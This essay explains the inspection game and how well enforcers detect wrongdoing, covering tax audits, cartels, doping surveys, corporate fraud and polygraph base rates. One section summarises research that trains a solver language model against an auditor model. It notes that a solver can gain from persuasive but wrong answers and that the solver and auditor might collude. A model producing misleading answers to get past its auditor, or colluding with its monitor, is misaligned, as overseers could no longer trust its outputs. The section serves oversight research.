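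The 25% inspection rate is also the threshold probability for this citizen, who stands to gain 5 or lose 15. Self-interested inspectors therefore raise the risk of detection only to this threshold. They have no reason to raise it further, and some violations must continue because inspectors would otherwise have no reason to inspect.

Now suppose the government doubles the penalty to 40. At the old inspection rate, a citizen who commits a violation loses 5 on average, so citizens stop violating. The inspectors find nothing, lose 2 on every inspection and cut back. Once they check fewer than one citizen in eight, citizens again gain on average from violations. The new equilibrium has half as many inspections as the old one and just as many violations.

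| | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 25% | 20% |
| Penalty doubled to 40 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Gain from violating halved to 2.5 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Cost of inspecting halved to 1 | 25% | 10% |
| Inspector's reward doubled to 20 | 25% | 10% |

Each side's payoffs affect only what the other side does. To reduce violations, the government has to make inspecting cheaper or more rewarding.

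### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

The political scientist George Tsebelis used this result to attack the economics of crime. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), he compares a person deciding whether to go out without an umbrella with a driver deciding whether to speed. The first person can treat the chance of rain as fixed, because it doesn't depend on how many people go out. The driver's chance of being caught does depend on what people do, because the police respond to how much people speed. Tsebelis calls treating that chance as fixed the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint, and he thinks Becker's fixed-probability model relies on it.

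The proof in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) covers any payoffs for which drivers prefer to speed only when the police are absent, and the police prefer to enforce the law only when drivers speed. It also applies to rewards for honesty. Welfare policies that make an honest life more attractive should reduce crime at first, but the police then relax and crime returns to its old level. Tsebelis accepts that a heavier penalty may also work for a while, until the police notice the change. He concludes that a government that wants less crime has to change the payoffs of the police.

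Other political theorists questioned how general the result was. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Further Reflections on the Counterintuitive Results of Mixed Equilibria Games*, found that it holds only in some games, depending on how the players are linked. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, replied with two more models that gave the same result, one in which the police and the public are uncertain about each other and another in which they have more options.

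This result depends heavily on the assumption that the inspector's reward stays the same when the penalty rises. If inspectors kept the fines they imposed, the reward r would equal the fine F, and the violation rate would be k/F. With a fine of 20 and an inspection cost k of 2, 10% of citizens would violate, and doubling the fine would reduce this to 5%. Heavier penalties would also reduce violations, but by less, if inspectors earned more credit for catching offences that carry them.

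Bonuses for complying citizens can also affect inspectors. Suppose the inspector must pay a bonus of 2 to each citizen found complying. Inspections then break even only when 33% of citizens violate, up from 20%, so the bonus encourages violations. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) tested a game in which theory predicts that fines deter violations and bonuses encourage them. In the experiment, fines did deter violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted.

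### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested Tsebelis's prediction on 196 students in Leipzig. The students first earned money in a quiz, and the computer then made half of them inspectors and gave the other half the chance to steal. In each of 30 rounds, it formed new groups of four, in which two students could steal from each other and each had their own inspector. For each theft, the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Inspectors spent 5 points on each inspection and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft.

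The penalty for theft was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest. In equilibrium, the students should have stolen half the time under either penalty, while inspections should have fallen from 83% under the lower penalty to 20% under the higher one. Rauhut and Junker (2009) report the actual rates in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. The ranges in the table cover the middle half of the average rates in each set of 15 rounds.

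| | Predicted | Low penalty first | High penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts, penalty of 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Thefts, penalty of 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspections, penalty of 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspections, penalty of 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors looked less when the penalty was higher, as Tsebelis predicted, but the drop was much smaller than his theory predicts. Thefts also fell, although the theory predicts that they would not. *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game* (Rauhut 2006), an early analysis of the data, estimated that the higher penalty reduced thefts by 21 percentage points and inspections by 15.

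Neither the inspectors nor the students who could steal fully exploited the other group's mistakes. With the low penalty, inspectors looked about 55% of the time, so a theft gained 1.7 points on average and a self-interested student would always have stolen. With the high penalty and an inspection rate of 40%, a theft lost 5 points on average, but at least a third of the students still stole in most rounds. With the low penalty, inspectors could have gained about a point from each inspection, but nearly half the time they didn't look.

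To look for an explanation, Rauhut and Junker simulated players who remembered how often they had met thieves or inspectors and chose whatever would have earned them the most. When the players made no errors, thefts and inspections rose and fell but averaged close to the equilibrium rates. The simulations matched the students' behavior well only when about half the weight in each decision was random. This randomness kept inspectors from cutting back as far as they would have without errors, so the heavier penalty still deterred theft. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational.

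That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Rauhut and Junker chose the amount of randomness that fitted the data, and they acknowledge that their results depend on the kind of randomness they assumed. Random choice pulls every rate towards 50%, which is roughly what happened in the experiment. Other explanations might also fit, such as that inspectors disliked letting thieves escape.

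A later experiment tested the other half of the theory, which says that giving inspectors stronger incentives should reduce crime without increasing inspections. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, had 200 subjects play a similar game and varied the inspectors' incentives. Stronger incentives reduced crime, as predicted, but also increased inspections. In both experiments, changing one side's payoffs affected both sides, whereas Tsebelis predicted it would affect only the other side.

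Inspectors may even look harder when penalties rise. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 subjects into groups of three. One member could take a donation meant for the German Red Cross, and another, the enforcer, paid for a detection probability between 25% and 85%. Enforcers earned nothing by catching anyone, so a purely self-interested one would always have bought the cheapest level. Yet they chose higher detection probabilities at higher penalties when a participant had chosen the penalty, though not when a computer had picked it at random.

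Friehe and colleagues suggest that enforcers take a deliberately chosen penalty as a signal of how seriously to treat an offence. Few participants chose to set the heaviest penalties, so the evidence for those is thin. The potential takers did not see the connection. About a third expected more detection at higher penalties and about a third expected less, so on average their estimates hardly changed. Takings fell at higher penalties, but not because people expected to be caught more often.

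### Players who copy what works

Tsebelis argued that his result would hold even if people didn't calculate perfectly and merely switched to whatever had been working better. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, examined this claim in a model where citizens and inspectors copy more successful members of their own group.

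In very large populations, the violation and inspection rates never settle. When violations are common, more inspectors start to look. Citizens then copy those who comply, inspecting stops being worthwhile, and inspectors copy those who don't inspect. Over a full cycle, the violation rate averages exactly k/r and the inspection rate exactly g/F, so heavier penalties still don't reduce violations on average. But they can make the swings larger, with crime falling almost to zero and later spreading to nearly everyone.

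These swings matter in smaller populations because a behavior can disappear by chance when only a few people still engage in it. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, starting with half of the citizens violating and half of the inspectors looking. They ran the simulation 100,000 times for each combination of payoffs. Crime almost always died out when the penalty was far above the gain from violating, because the cycle brought the number of violators so close to zero that a small random change was enough to eliminate violations.

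Violation also died out when the penalty was barely above the gain. Violating is then worthwhile unless inspections are very frequent, so nearly all the inspectors end up inspecting. Once they all happen to inspect, the remaining violators switch to compliance. Penalties between these extremes worked worst, and often ended with every citizen violating.

This result restores an effect of penalties, but it depends on the strong assumption that players can copy only what someone else is already doing. A choice that has died out therefore never comes back. In a real town where nobody inspects, someone would eventually try breaking the rule again and gain from it. The result is safer to read as evidence that penalties affect the size of the swings than as evidence that a very light or very heavy penalty would end crime.

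When there are very few inspectors per citizen, the penalty stops mattering, and the outcome depends on whether crime starts above or below k/r, the level at which inspections break even. If it starts above, all the inspectors soon inspect and crime dies out. If it starts below, inspectors find too little crime to cover their costs, so they all stop inspecting, and then everyone breaks the rule.

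### Inspecting when there is nothing to find

In all these models, inspectors stop inspecting when it no longer benefits them. An inspectorate that could commit to continuing would do much better. With the original payoffs, it could announce that it will check slightly more than 25% of citizens whatever happens, and self-interested citizens who believed this would all comply.

Heavier penalties help such an inspectorate. At a penalty of 40, it needs to check only slightly more than 12.5% of citizens, so it can halve its costs without increasing violations. If it can check only 15%, the heavier penalty changes the outcome from universal violation to universal compliance. Becker's trade-off between severity and detection holds again once inspectors set their rate in advance and keep to it.

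Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a general version for an office that pays benefits and announces how often it will audit each kind of claim. A heavier penalty never leaves the office worse off, because the office can reduce its audits in proportion and applicants will behave as before. This holds even if applicants always choose the equilibrium that is worst for the office.

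One of their examples shows how exact the commitment may have to be. Half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and anyone caught falsely claiming the larger payment loses 4. A false claim gains 1, so an audit chance above 25% deters it. If the office audits slightly more than a quarter of the larger claims, everyone is honest and its payoff is nearly 1.875. If it audits slightly less, everyone who can overclaim does, and its payoff drops to about 0.25.

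Such a promise is hard to keep when everyone complies. In the original example, an inspectorate that checks a quarter of citizens spends 0.5 per citizen and never earns a reward. Inspectors paid per violator caught would lose money, so the inspectorate would have to pay them for checking, from a budget that didn't shrink when they found nothing.

An inspectorate that deals with the same public for years may also keep its promise to protect its reputation. Suppose it counts each violation as a loss of 5. In the mixed equilibrium, 20% of citizens violate and inspections only cover their costs, so the inspectorate loses 1 per citizen in every round. Steady inspections that prevent all violations cost about 0.5 per citizen. Skipping a round saves that 0.5 once, but if the public finds out and goes back to violating at the old rate, the inspectorate loses an extra 0.5 in every later round. So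 it has reason to keep inspecting if its discount factor is at least about 0.5.

### When nobody finds anything

This kind of reputation depends on the public knowing how often inspections happen, which people may not be able to work out from published findings. If inspectors check 25% of citizens and 20% violate, they catch 5% of citizens. They would catch the same share if they checked 10% and half the citizens violated. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a working paper on delegated monitoring, points out that the number of detected offenders may therefore be a poor guide to how common an offence is.

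This makes it hard for a government to manage its inspectors. The published version of *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser 2016) models an authority that can see neither how hard its monitors work nor how many people misbehave. Raising the penalty can then weaken deterrence, because it reduces the most monitoring the authority can induce.

When no violations are found, inspectors may have looked and found nothing, or they may never have come. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, studies what a firm learns in each case. The firm doesn't know whether its inspector can audit regularly or has so little capacity that audits are always rare. Both sides can see whether an audit takes place. An audit may miss a violation, but if it finds one, the relationship ends.

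Suppose one inspector in five is short of capacity and audits in only 10% of periods, while the others work as hard as they can and audit in 50%. A firm with no other information expects an audit 42% of the time. After four periods without one, the probability that its inspector is short of capacity rises from 20% to about 72%, and the firm expects an audit only 21% of the time. If audits always uncover violations and the firm complies only when the chance of detection is at least 25%, it will now start to break the rules.

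The inspector may be working as hard as ever. In what Lukyanov calls a capacity trap, every firm willing to violate does so, even though any inspector able to make an effort is making the greatest effort possible. Each further missed audit makes the firm more confident that it can get away with violating.

A clean audit has the opposite effect on the firm. If an audit finally takes place in the fifth period, the firm's estimate of the probability that the inspector is short of capacity drops to about 34%, and the audit rate it expects rises to 36%. A clean audit also gives the inspector some evidence that the firm is one that always complies, while a missed audit gives no evidence about the firm.

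Someone who sees only a list of violations found can't tell audits that found nothing from audits that never took place. In the example, a firm that violates in every period has a 66% chance of going undetected for four periods if its inspector is short of capacity, but only a 6% chance otherwise. Over time, the dishonest firms that remain undetected are therefore increasingly those whose inspectors are short of capacity. A firm with no recorded violations over a long period may be honest, or it may be dishonest and rarely inspected.

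An inspectorate can reduce this problem by helping its weakest inspectors audit more often, even if its best inspectors then audit less often. Suppose inspectors short of capacity audited in 30% of periods and the rest in 45%. The average would still be 42%, but after four periods without an audit the firm would put the chance of one in the next period at 39% instead of 21%, because the missed audits would be much weaker evidence that its inspector was short of capacity.

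Lukyanov's theorem shows that a long enough run of missed audits leads to the trap, but it doesn't show that such runs are common. The proof can require a very long run when firms care a great deal about the future. The theorem also assumes that a capable inspector who makes little effort still audits more often than one who is short of capacity. Without that assumption, a lack of audits could mean that a capable inspector is making little effort, rather than that the inspector is short of capacity.

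### One language model checks another

The inspection game also applies when both players are computer programs that learn from rewards. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train two language models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to challenge the answers. The paper assumes that under ordinary training, the solver can gain from a persuasive but wrong answer.

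Call this gain Ω. The solver receives a reward A for an answer that is good or goes unaudited and a lower reward M for a bad one that the auditor catches. The auditor earns C for a catch, pays K for each audit and pays a further P for challenging a good answer. In the mixed equilibrium,

audit rate = Ω / (A − M)

share of good answers = (C − K) / (C + P)

The first formula is g/F again. The share of bad answers is (K + P)/(C + P), which is k/r when P is zero. Harsher penalties for the solver therefore reduce auditing and leave the share of bad answers unchanged. A charge for false alarms, P, increases that share, for the same reason that a bonus for honest citizens did. With K at 2 and C at 10, raising P from 0 to 2 increases the share from 20% to 33%.

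The designer would like the solver to answer well with hardly any audits, but no fixed set of rewards makes that an equilibrium as long as Ω is above zero. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that training need not settle at the mixed equilibrium. Their remedy uses the fact that models change gradually. If a controller keeps adjusting the rewards during training, it may be able to hold the pair near the desired point even though they would drift away from it under fixed rewards. (They set both models' rewards together partly because a solver and an auditor might otherwise collude.)

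They tested this on programming problems with a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor read the program and either wrote a single test meant to expose a bug or let it pass. The researchers then ran the program against known tests to check whether it was correct. They assigned a value of 1 to a correct answer that the auditor let pass, 0.5 to a wrong answer that the auditor caught, 0.1 to a refusal, −0.3 to a false alarm and −1 to an uncaught error.

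These values represented what the researchers wanted, and the training rewards were only a means of achieving it. In each of 80 stages, the controller picked one of eight sets of rewards, trained the solver and then the auditor with it, and measured the results on fresh problems. The controller was more likely to pick sets that had worked well recently, but it kept trying the others.

The study counts every wrong program the solver submits as a hallucination. With the adjusted rewards, the hallucination rate on problems held back from training fell from 61.9% of all responses to 28.6%. After the same amount of training, the rate was 59.8% under the best alternative, which trained both models with one fixed set of rewards. Training the solver without an auditor left the rate at 62.2%.

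On a separate set of 400 programming tasks, the hallucination rate was 57% with adjusted rewards and 84% with a fixed reward for correct answers. The rate was lower partly because the solver trained with adjusted rewards refused more often. It was more reliable when it did answer, but it solved fewer tasks overall than the model trained with the fixed reward.

Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be luck. The comparison also shows only that adjusting the rewards helped, and doesn't test the theory's prediction that auditors look less when the solver's penalties rise. The behavior of Rauhut's subjects only partly matched that prediction.

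A penalty in training also works differently from a fine. Agarwal and colleagues say a model has an incentive to do something only in the sense that the training signal makes it more likely to do it, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. A fine can deter the traveller in Vienna even if she has never had to pay one, but the solver changes only when training rewards or penalises its answers. Training therefore never discourages an error the auditor always misses.

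A habit the solver forms in training can last after the auditor has gone, whereas a self-interested traveller stops buying tickets as soon as she learns that the inspectors have gone home. The ratio g/F is therefore the risk at which the traveller changes her mind, but for the solver it is the audit rate at which training, on average, pushes it neither towards bad answers nor away from them.

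## How much wrongdoing is caught

The researchers who trained the solver and the auditor could count every wrong program because they ran each one against known tests. Police forces, tax authorities and sports federations have no comparable way to count all the wrongdoing among the people they watch. This makes it hard to test premise 6 of the enforcement argument, that enforcers rarely detect wrongdoing as reliably as a high threshold requires.

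### The missing denominator

A detection rate is the share of offences that enforcers catch. Enforcers know how many offences they catch, but not how many people commit. Catching 1,000 offences is a rate of 50% if people committed 2,000 and 5% if they committed 20,000, and the enforcers' records would look the same in both cases.

Trends in the number of offenders caught have the same problem. The Sports Examiner reports that the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) counted 2,301 positive tests in 2023, up from 1,979 the year before. Its director general called the rise in violations a good sign that the system was catching more violators. He may be right, but the number would also rise if more athletes took drugs. Laboratories also analysed 12.5% more samples that year, according to AthleticsAfrica's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*, and the share that tested positive rose only from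 0.77% to 0.80%.

To estimate the total number of offences, researchers need evidence of those that enforcers did not notice. They have found different ways to get it for different kinds of wrongdoing.

### Corporate fraud after Arthur Andersen

When the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed too. About a fifth of large listed American companies had used Andersen and had to find a new auditor. The new auditors did not want to inherit a scandal, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were looking for the next Enron among Andersen's former clients.

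In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales used this sudden scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. They looked at misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and was revealed by the end of 2003. One measure was whether a company had to correct its published accounts for reasons other than a clerical slip. Their results imply that about 51 of 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) had to do this, against 117 of 2,404 other companies (4.9%).

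If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed all their misconduct, ordinary scrutiny exposes only 34% of misconduct (4.9/14.4). The same calculation for the other measures gives the rates in the table.

| Type of misconduct | Cases | Share exposed under ordinary scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud revealed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Restated accounts | 168 | 34% |
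| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Misconduct alleged by the US securities regulator (SEC) | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues rely most on the first two rows, because new auditors were most likely to find those kinds of misconduct. Together these rows give a best estimate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Lawsuits over securities fraud exposed about 3.4% of large companies in an average year, so the estimate implies that about 10% were committing such fraud.

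The assumption about Andersen's clients holds up fairly well. On eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from 1998 to 2000, they were not significantly worse than other companies. From 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, the two groups again had similar rates of exposure. The other assumption is almost certainly false, because even suspicious auditors miss some fraud, and any fraud they missed makes the true detection rate lower than 33%. The extra attention that every company received after Enron also probably exposed more fraud than usual among the other companies, so the usual detection rate is probably lower still.

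The small number of cases is a bigger weakness. The 29% in the first row depends on about seven former Andersen clients, and would have been 41% if two of those frauds had stayed hidden. The estimate also comes from one episode more than 20 years ago. It doesn't establish that the misconduct was deliberate, because the companies in these cases settled out of court. Dyck and colleagues explain that directors' insurance does not cover executives convicted in court, which gives executives a strong reason to settle.

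To count as detected here, a fraud must be punished as well as exposed. Between 2001 and 2014, the SEC published an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year, while shareholders filed 220 class actions. Even if every exposed fraud were punished, a 33% chance of exposure would deter a self-interested executive only if he stood to lose at least twice as much as he could gain from the fraud.

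### How long cartels last

The age of cartels when the authorities catch them gives some indication of how likely they were to be caught. If the chance of being caught is the same every year, the average age of the cartels caught is one divided by that chance. A textbook chapter called *Price Fixing* puts the average age of prosecuted American conspiracies at about seven years, which implies a yearly chance of 1/7, or about 14%.

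Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, reached a similar answer with a statistical model of how conspiracies begin and end, applied to a large sample of Department of Justice cases. They estimated that the chance of federal indictment in a given year was at most 13% to 17%. At 15% a year, a cartel has a 68% chance of indictment within seven years, so even a low yearly rate can mean that most long-lived cartels are indicted.

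But these durations come only from cartels that the authorities caught. Suppose half of all cartels have a 15% chance of being caught each year and the other half hide so well that nobody ever finds them. The court records would contain only cartels from the first half, and a researcher would estimate a risk of 15%, although the average for all cartels is 7.5%. This method can therefore give an upper limit for cartels in general, but it can't show how far below it the true rate is.

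The American Antitrust Institute (2014), which was campaigning for heavier penalties, put the chance that a cartel is ever caught and convicted at no more than 25%. A cartel with a 15% chance of being caught each year would exceed that within two years. Both figures can be right only if many cartels break up early on their own, or if the typical cartel is much better hidden than those that reach court.

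Detection can depend on luck. The chemical company Clariant bought a business from Hoechst, found evidence in it of a cartel in monochloroacetic acid, and reported the cartel to the American and European authorities. An employee of a company in the lysine cartel helped the FBI record meetings on video as evidence.

If a cartel member's yearly risk of being caught is 15%, the penalty must cost it about 5.7 times a year's illegal profit to make collusion unprofitable. If the risk is 7.5%, the penalty must cost more than 12 times a year's illegal profit.

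### Asking athletes in secret

Few athletes will admit to doping if the answer could end their careers. In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), Ulrich, Pope and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. Their method let athletes answer without incriminating themselves.

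Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If that person was born between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete said whether the birthday fell in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete said whether they had knowingly broken the doping rules in the past 12 months. Only the athlete knew which question they were answering, so a "yes" did not reveal whether that athlete had broken the rules.

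The total number of yes answers does give an estimate of the share of dopers in the group. Out of 1,000 athletes, about 329 should get the birthday question, and about half of those, or 164, should answer yes. If 457 athletes answer yes, the other 293 must come from the 671 who got the doping question. The share of dopers is then 293/671, or about 44%.

That is close to the actual result at the World Championships, 43.6%. At the Pan-Arab Games, the result was 57.1%. Two of the 440 athletes who took a drug test at the World Championships tested positive (0.5%), as did 24 of 670 at the Pan-Arab Games (3.6%).

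Dividing one percentage by the other would not give the detection rate. The survey covered a whole year, while a test can find only what is still detectable that day, and athletes are also tested at other times. But the gap is probably too large for timing alone to explain.

Some athletes may not have followed the instructions. Ulrich and colleagues argue that the most likely errors, such as dopers lying anyway, would make the estimates too low. They also found that the athletes who answered fastest said yes more often, perhaps because they kept tapping the same button. Excluding the fastest 30% or more of athletes lowers the estimates to 30–31% and 45–49%.

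#### A second survey with a different answer

The researchers also tried another method at the same events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had about a one in two chance of being true, so a group with no dopers should average two true statements. The amount by which the average exceeded two would be the share of dopers.

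At both events the average was below two, which would mean that fewer than 0% of athletes doped. Some athletes must have reported too few true statements, and the estimate of doping depends on why. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, assumed that some athletes ignored the instructions and picked a low answer at random. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that athletes might also have miscounted, because they had to add up the true statements in their heads.

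| | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Birthday-or-doping question | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Counting method, some athletes answer at random | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Counting method, some true statements left out | 36.7% | 39.9% |

The two explanations fit the counting data about equally well overall. Answers to a control question about vitamins and other food supplements count against the lower estimates. In a review of other studies, about 70% of elite athletes used supplements. The birthday method also gave 70% at the Pan-Arab Games, but Petróczi and colleagues' analysis of the counting method gave only 8.6%.

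The higher doping figures may still be wrong. Petróczi and colleagues collected other estimates for elite sport, and most were between 0% and 25%, although Ulrich and colleagues point out that many came from less competitive events. Another study used both methods on the same people and got estimates of 55.4% with one and 12.8% with the other. Much of the difference therefore comes from how researchers ask the question.

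At the World Championships, even the lowest survey estimate is about 40 times the share of positive tests. At the Pan-Arab Games, the lowest estimate is too imprecise to show that more athletes doped than tested positive, since its 95% confidence interval (1.8% to 19.4%) includes the 3.6% who tested positive. All these figures date from 2011, and Ulrich and colleagues warn that their analysis does not show how common doping is today.

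Anti-doping authorities seem to be much better at punishing doping than at detecting it. In 2023 they imposed 2,005 sanctions, about 87 for every 100 positive tests. Seattle's bus inspectors, by contrast, could easily identify riders without tickets, but they cited few of them and collected nothing from those they did.

### Crimes with victims

A burglary usually has a victim who knows about it, even if the police don't. Governments can therefore estimate how many burglaries occur, including unreported ones, by asking a large sample of households what crimes they have suffered and whether they reported them. Police and court records show how many reported crimes led to a suspect, a charge and a conviction.

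Multiplying these rates together gives the chance that a burglary ends in punishment. Suppose, for illustration, that victims report half of all burglaries, the police identify a suspect in 15% of those, prosecutors charge 80% of the suspects and courts convict 70% of the people charged. The chance of conviction is then 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 4%. At that rate, a convicted burglar would have to lose about 24 times what he stood to gain for the risk of punishment to outweigh the gain.

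With these numbers, convicting everyone charged would raise the chance of punishment to only 6%, while identifying twice as many suspects would raise it to more than 8%. If a police force published only its success rate for reported burglaries, the figure would be 15%, nearly four times the chance of punishment.

Victim surveys have gaps too. People forget incidents or misremember when they happened, and some will not tell an interviewer about violence at home. A shop may not know whether its missing stock was stolen or miscounted. Offences such as drug dealing and bribery often have no victim who would report them, so researchers have to study them with indirect methods like those used for cartels and doping.

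A rate per crime also understates the chance that a frequent burglar will eventually face a court, since small risks add up.

### Income that somebody else reports

Wages and bank interest are a clear exception to these low rates. In many countries, employers tell the tax authority what they paid each worker, and banks report the interest they paid each customer. The authority can compare these reports with tax returns by computer, so if an employee leaves out part of her salary, her return won't match her employer's report.

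Henrik Kleven and colleagues studied how much difference this makes in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (2011), an experiment with the Danish tax authority. They selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 tax filers. Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a randomly chosen half and left the other half unaudited, so the results did not depend on whom the authority already suspected.

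Evasion was close to zero for income that third parties had reported, such as salaries, but substantial for income that only the taxpayers reported. The next year, the researchers sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The letters increased self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties. The authority already knew about that income, so an audit threat could hardly raise the risk of hiding it.

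This helps explain why so many Americans pay income tax even though the audit rate is far below the 83% threshold calculated earlier. The audit rate is a poor measure of the risk for someone who hides a salary, though a better one for a self-employed plumber who takes cash.

#### What American taxpayers leave out

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates that about $696 billion in tax for 2022 was not paid on time, a shortfall known as the tax gap. KBIA's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) still uses this figure. Late payments and enforcement reduce the gap to $606 billion, so only about 13% of the missing money is ever recovered, and some of that comes from people who just paid late.

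The tax gap is concentrated in income that nobody else reports. According to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, individuals underpaid $381 billion because they reported too little on their income tax returns. Income with little or no third-party reporting accounted for $179 billion (47%) of this, including $117 billion from nonfarm sole proprietors. The IRS finds that compliance is higher where third parties report income and higher still where employers also withhold the tax. With withholding, the IRS doesn't need to collect the tax from the worker, because the employer sends in the money before the worker receives it.

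These estimates also depend on a total that is hard to measure. The 2022 figures are mostly projections from audits of the tax years 2014 to 2016, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2024). They leave out tax on illegal activities, and the IRS says it takes time to learn how to find unreported income from newer sources such as digital assets. The next official update is overdue, so 2022 remains the latest year with an estimate, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026).

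Deliberate fraud is even harder to count, because a wrong tax return may be an honest mistake. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made its first estimate in *Tax Fraud* (2026), putting the annual loss between $116 billion and $304 billion. That is roughly 2% to 6% of all tax owed, according to Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds*. The head of the IRS objected that the GAO's definition of fraud was too broad.

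Computers can check wages against employers' reports without auditors, but catching evasion on income that nobody else reports, such as a sole trader's cash takings, requires auditors. The IRS cut its enforcement and collection staff by 27%, and the revenue from audits fell from $10 billion in the 2024 fiscal year to $6.5 billion in 2025. Audits of partnerships fell by 76% between 2023 and 2025.

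#### Why other enforcers can't copy it

An employer's report completes most of the five steps from act to punishment before anyone cheats. It gives the worker's name and earnings and serves as evidence against her. It also covers everyone on the payroll, so enforcers do not have to choose whom to inspect.

The system depends on the employer having little reason to lie. A company normally deducts wages from its taxable profit. If it pays tax at 25% and hides $1,000 of wages, its tax bill rises by $250. A large company would also need everyone who handles the payroll to keep quiet, and any of them might later report it.

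Third-party reporting fails when both sides gain from secrecy. A householder who pays a builder in cash may get a lower price, and usually couldn't have deducted the payment anyway. An employer can also gain by paying part of a salary in cash, if it saves enough in payroll taxes to make up for the lost deduction. Third parties don't report these payments, so the near-zero evasion rate in Denmark applies only to transactions that somebody had already chosen to report.

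For most wrongdoing, nobody both knows the facts and reports them routinely, as an employer does with payroll. A burglar's victim learns of the crime but usually not who did it. A doping athlete's doctor and coach may know everything, but they share in the athlete's success. Members of a cartel know who is involved, and competition authorities offer immunity to the first one that confesses. Unlike an employer, that member has to betray its partners and admit its own offence.

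Even within the tax system, third parties can report only what they see. If banks reported every card payment a plumber received, he could no longer safely hide those payments, but he could still ask customers for cash or overstate what he spent on pipes.

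## Why monitoring at scale misses wrongdoing

Most monitors, unlike an employer reporting its payroll, have to choose where to look, rely on imperfect tests and deal with people who change their behaviour to avoid detection. Each of these problems can cause them to miss wrongdoing, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Too few checks

Suppose an inspector looks after 20 warehouses, one of which has a blocked fire exit. She has time to visit eight a month, which she picks at random, and a visit to the right warehouse reveals the problem 80% of the time. If n is the number of warehouses, m the number she visits and s the chance that a visit reveals a problem that is there, her chance of finding it in a given month is

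sm/n = 0.8 × 8/20 = 32%

The chance of finding the problem within three months is 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%, and it takes eight months to pass 95%. Even if she visited all 20 warehouses every month, she would have only an 80% chance of finding it in the first month, because one visit in five fails.

The three-month figure assumes that the months are independent, meaning that she picks a fresh random sample each time and that a problem she has overlooked once is no harder to find on the next visit. The result changes a good deal if she works differently.

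| How the inspector works | Chance of finding the problem within three months |
|---|---|
| Fresh random sample each month | 69% |
| The same, but she never recognises one kind of problem in five and always recognises the rest | 63% |
| The same eight warehouses every month | 40% |
| All 20 warehouses in turn | 83% |

When problems stay where they are, visiting the warehouses in turn works best because she never goes back to one before she has seen all the others. But an owner who knows the order can block the exit the day after her visit and clear it before she returns.

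### Rare wrongdoing and false alarms

Testing everyone avoids having to choose whom to test, but most tests sometimes accuse innocent people. How much this matters depends on the base rate, the share of people tested who are guilty.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detectors for the American government, gives the example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Examiners can set the test to fail people on slight evidence or only on strong evidence.

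| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that someone is guilty once a test has flagged them. If r is the base rate, h the share of guilty people who fail and a the share of innocent people who fail, that probability is

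hr / (hr + a(1 − r))

At the sensitive setting, the test correctly fails 80% of spies (h) and wrongly fails 16% of loyal employees (a), and 0.1% of employees are spies (r). Because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, about 200 loyal employees fail for each spy who fails.

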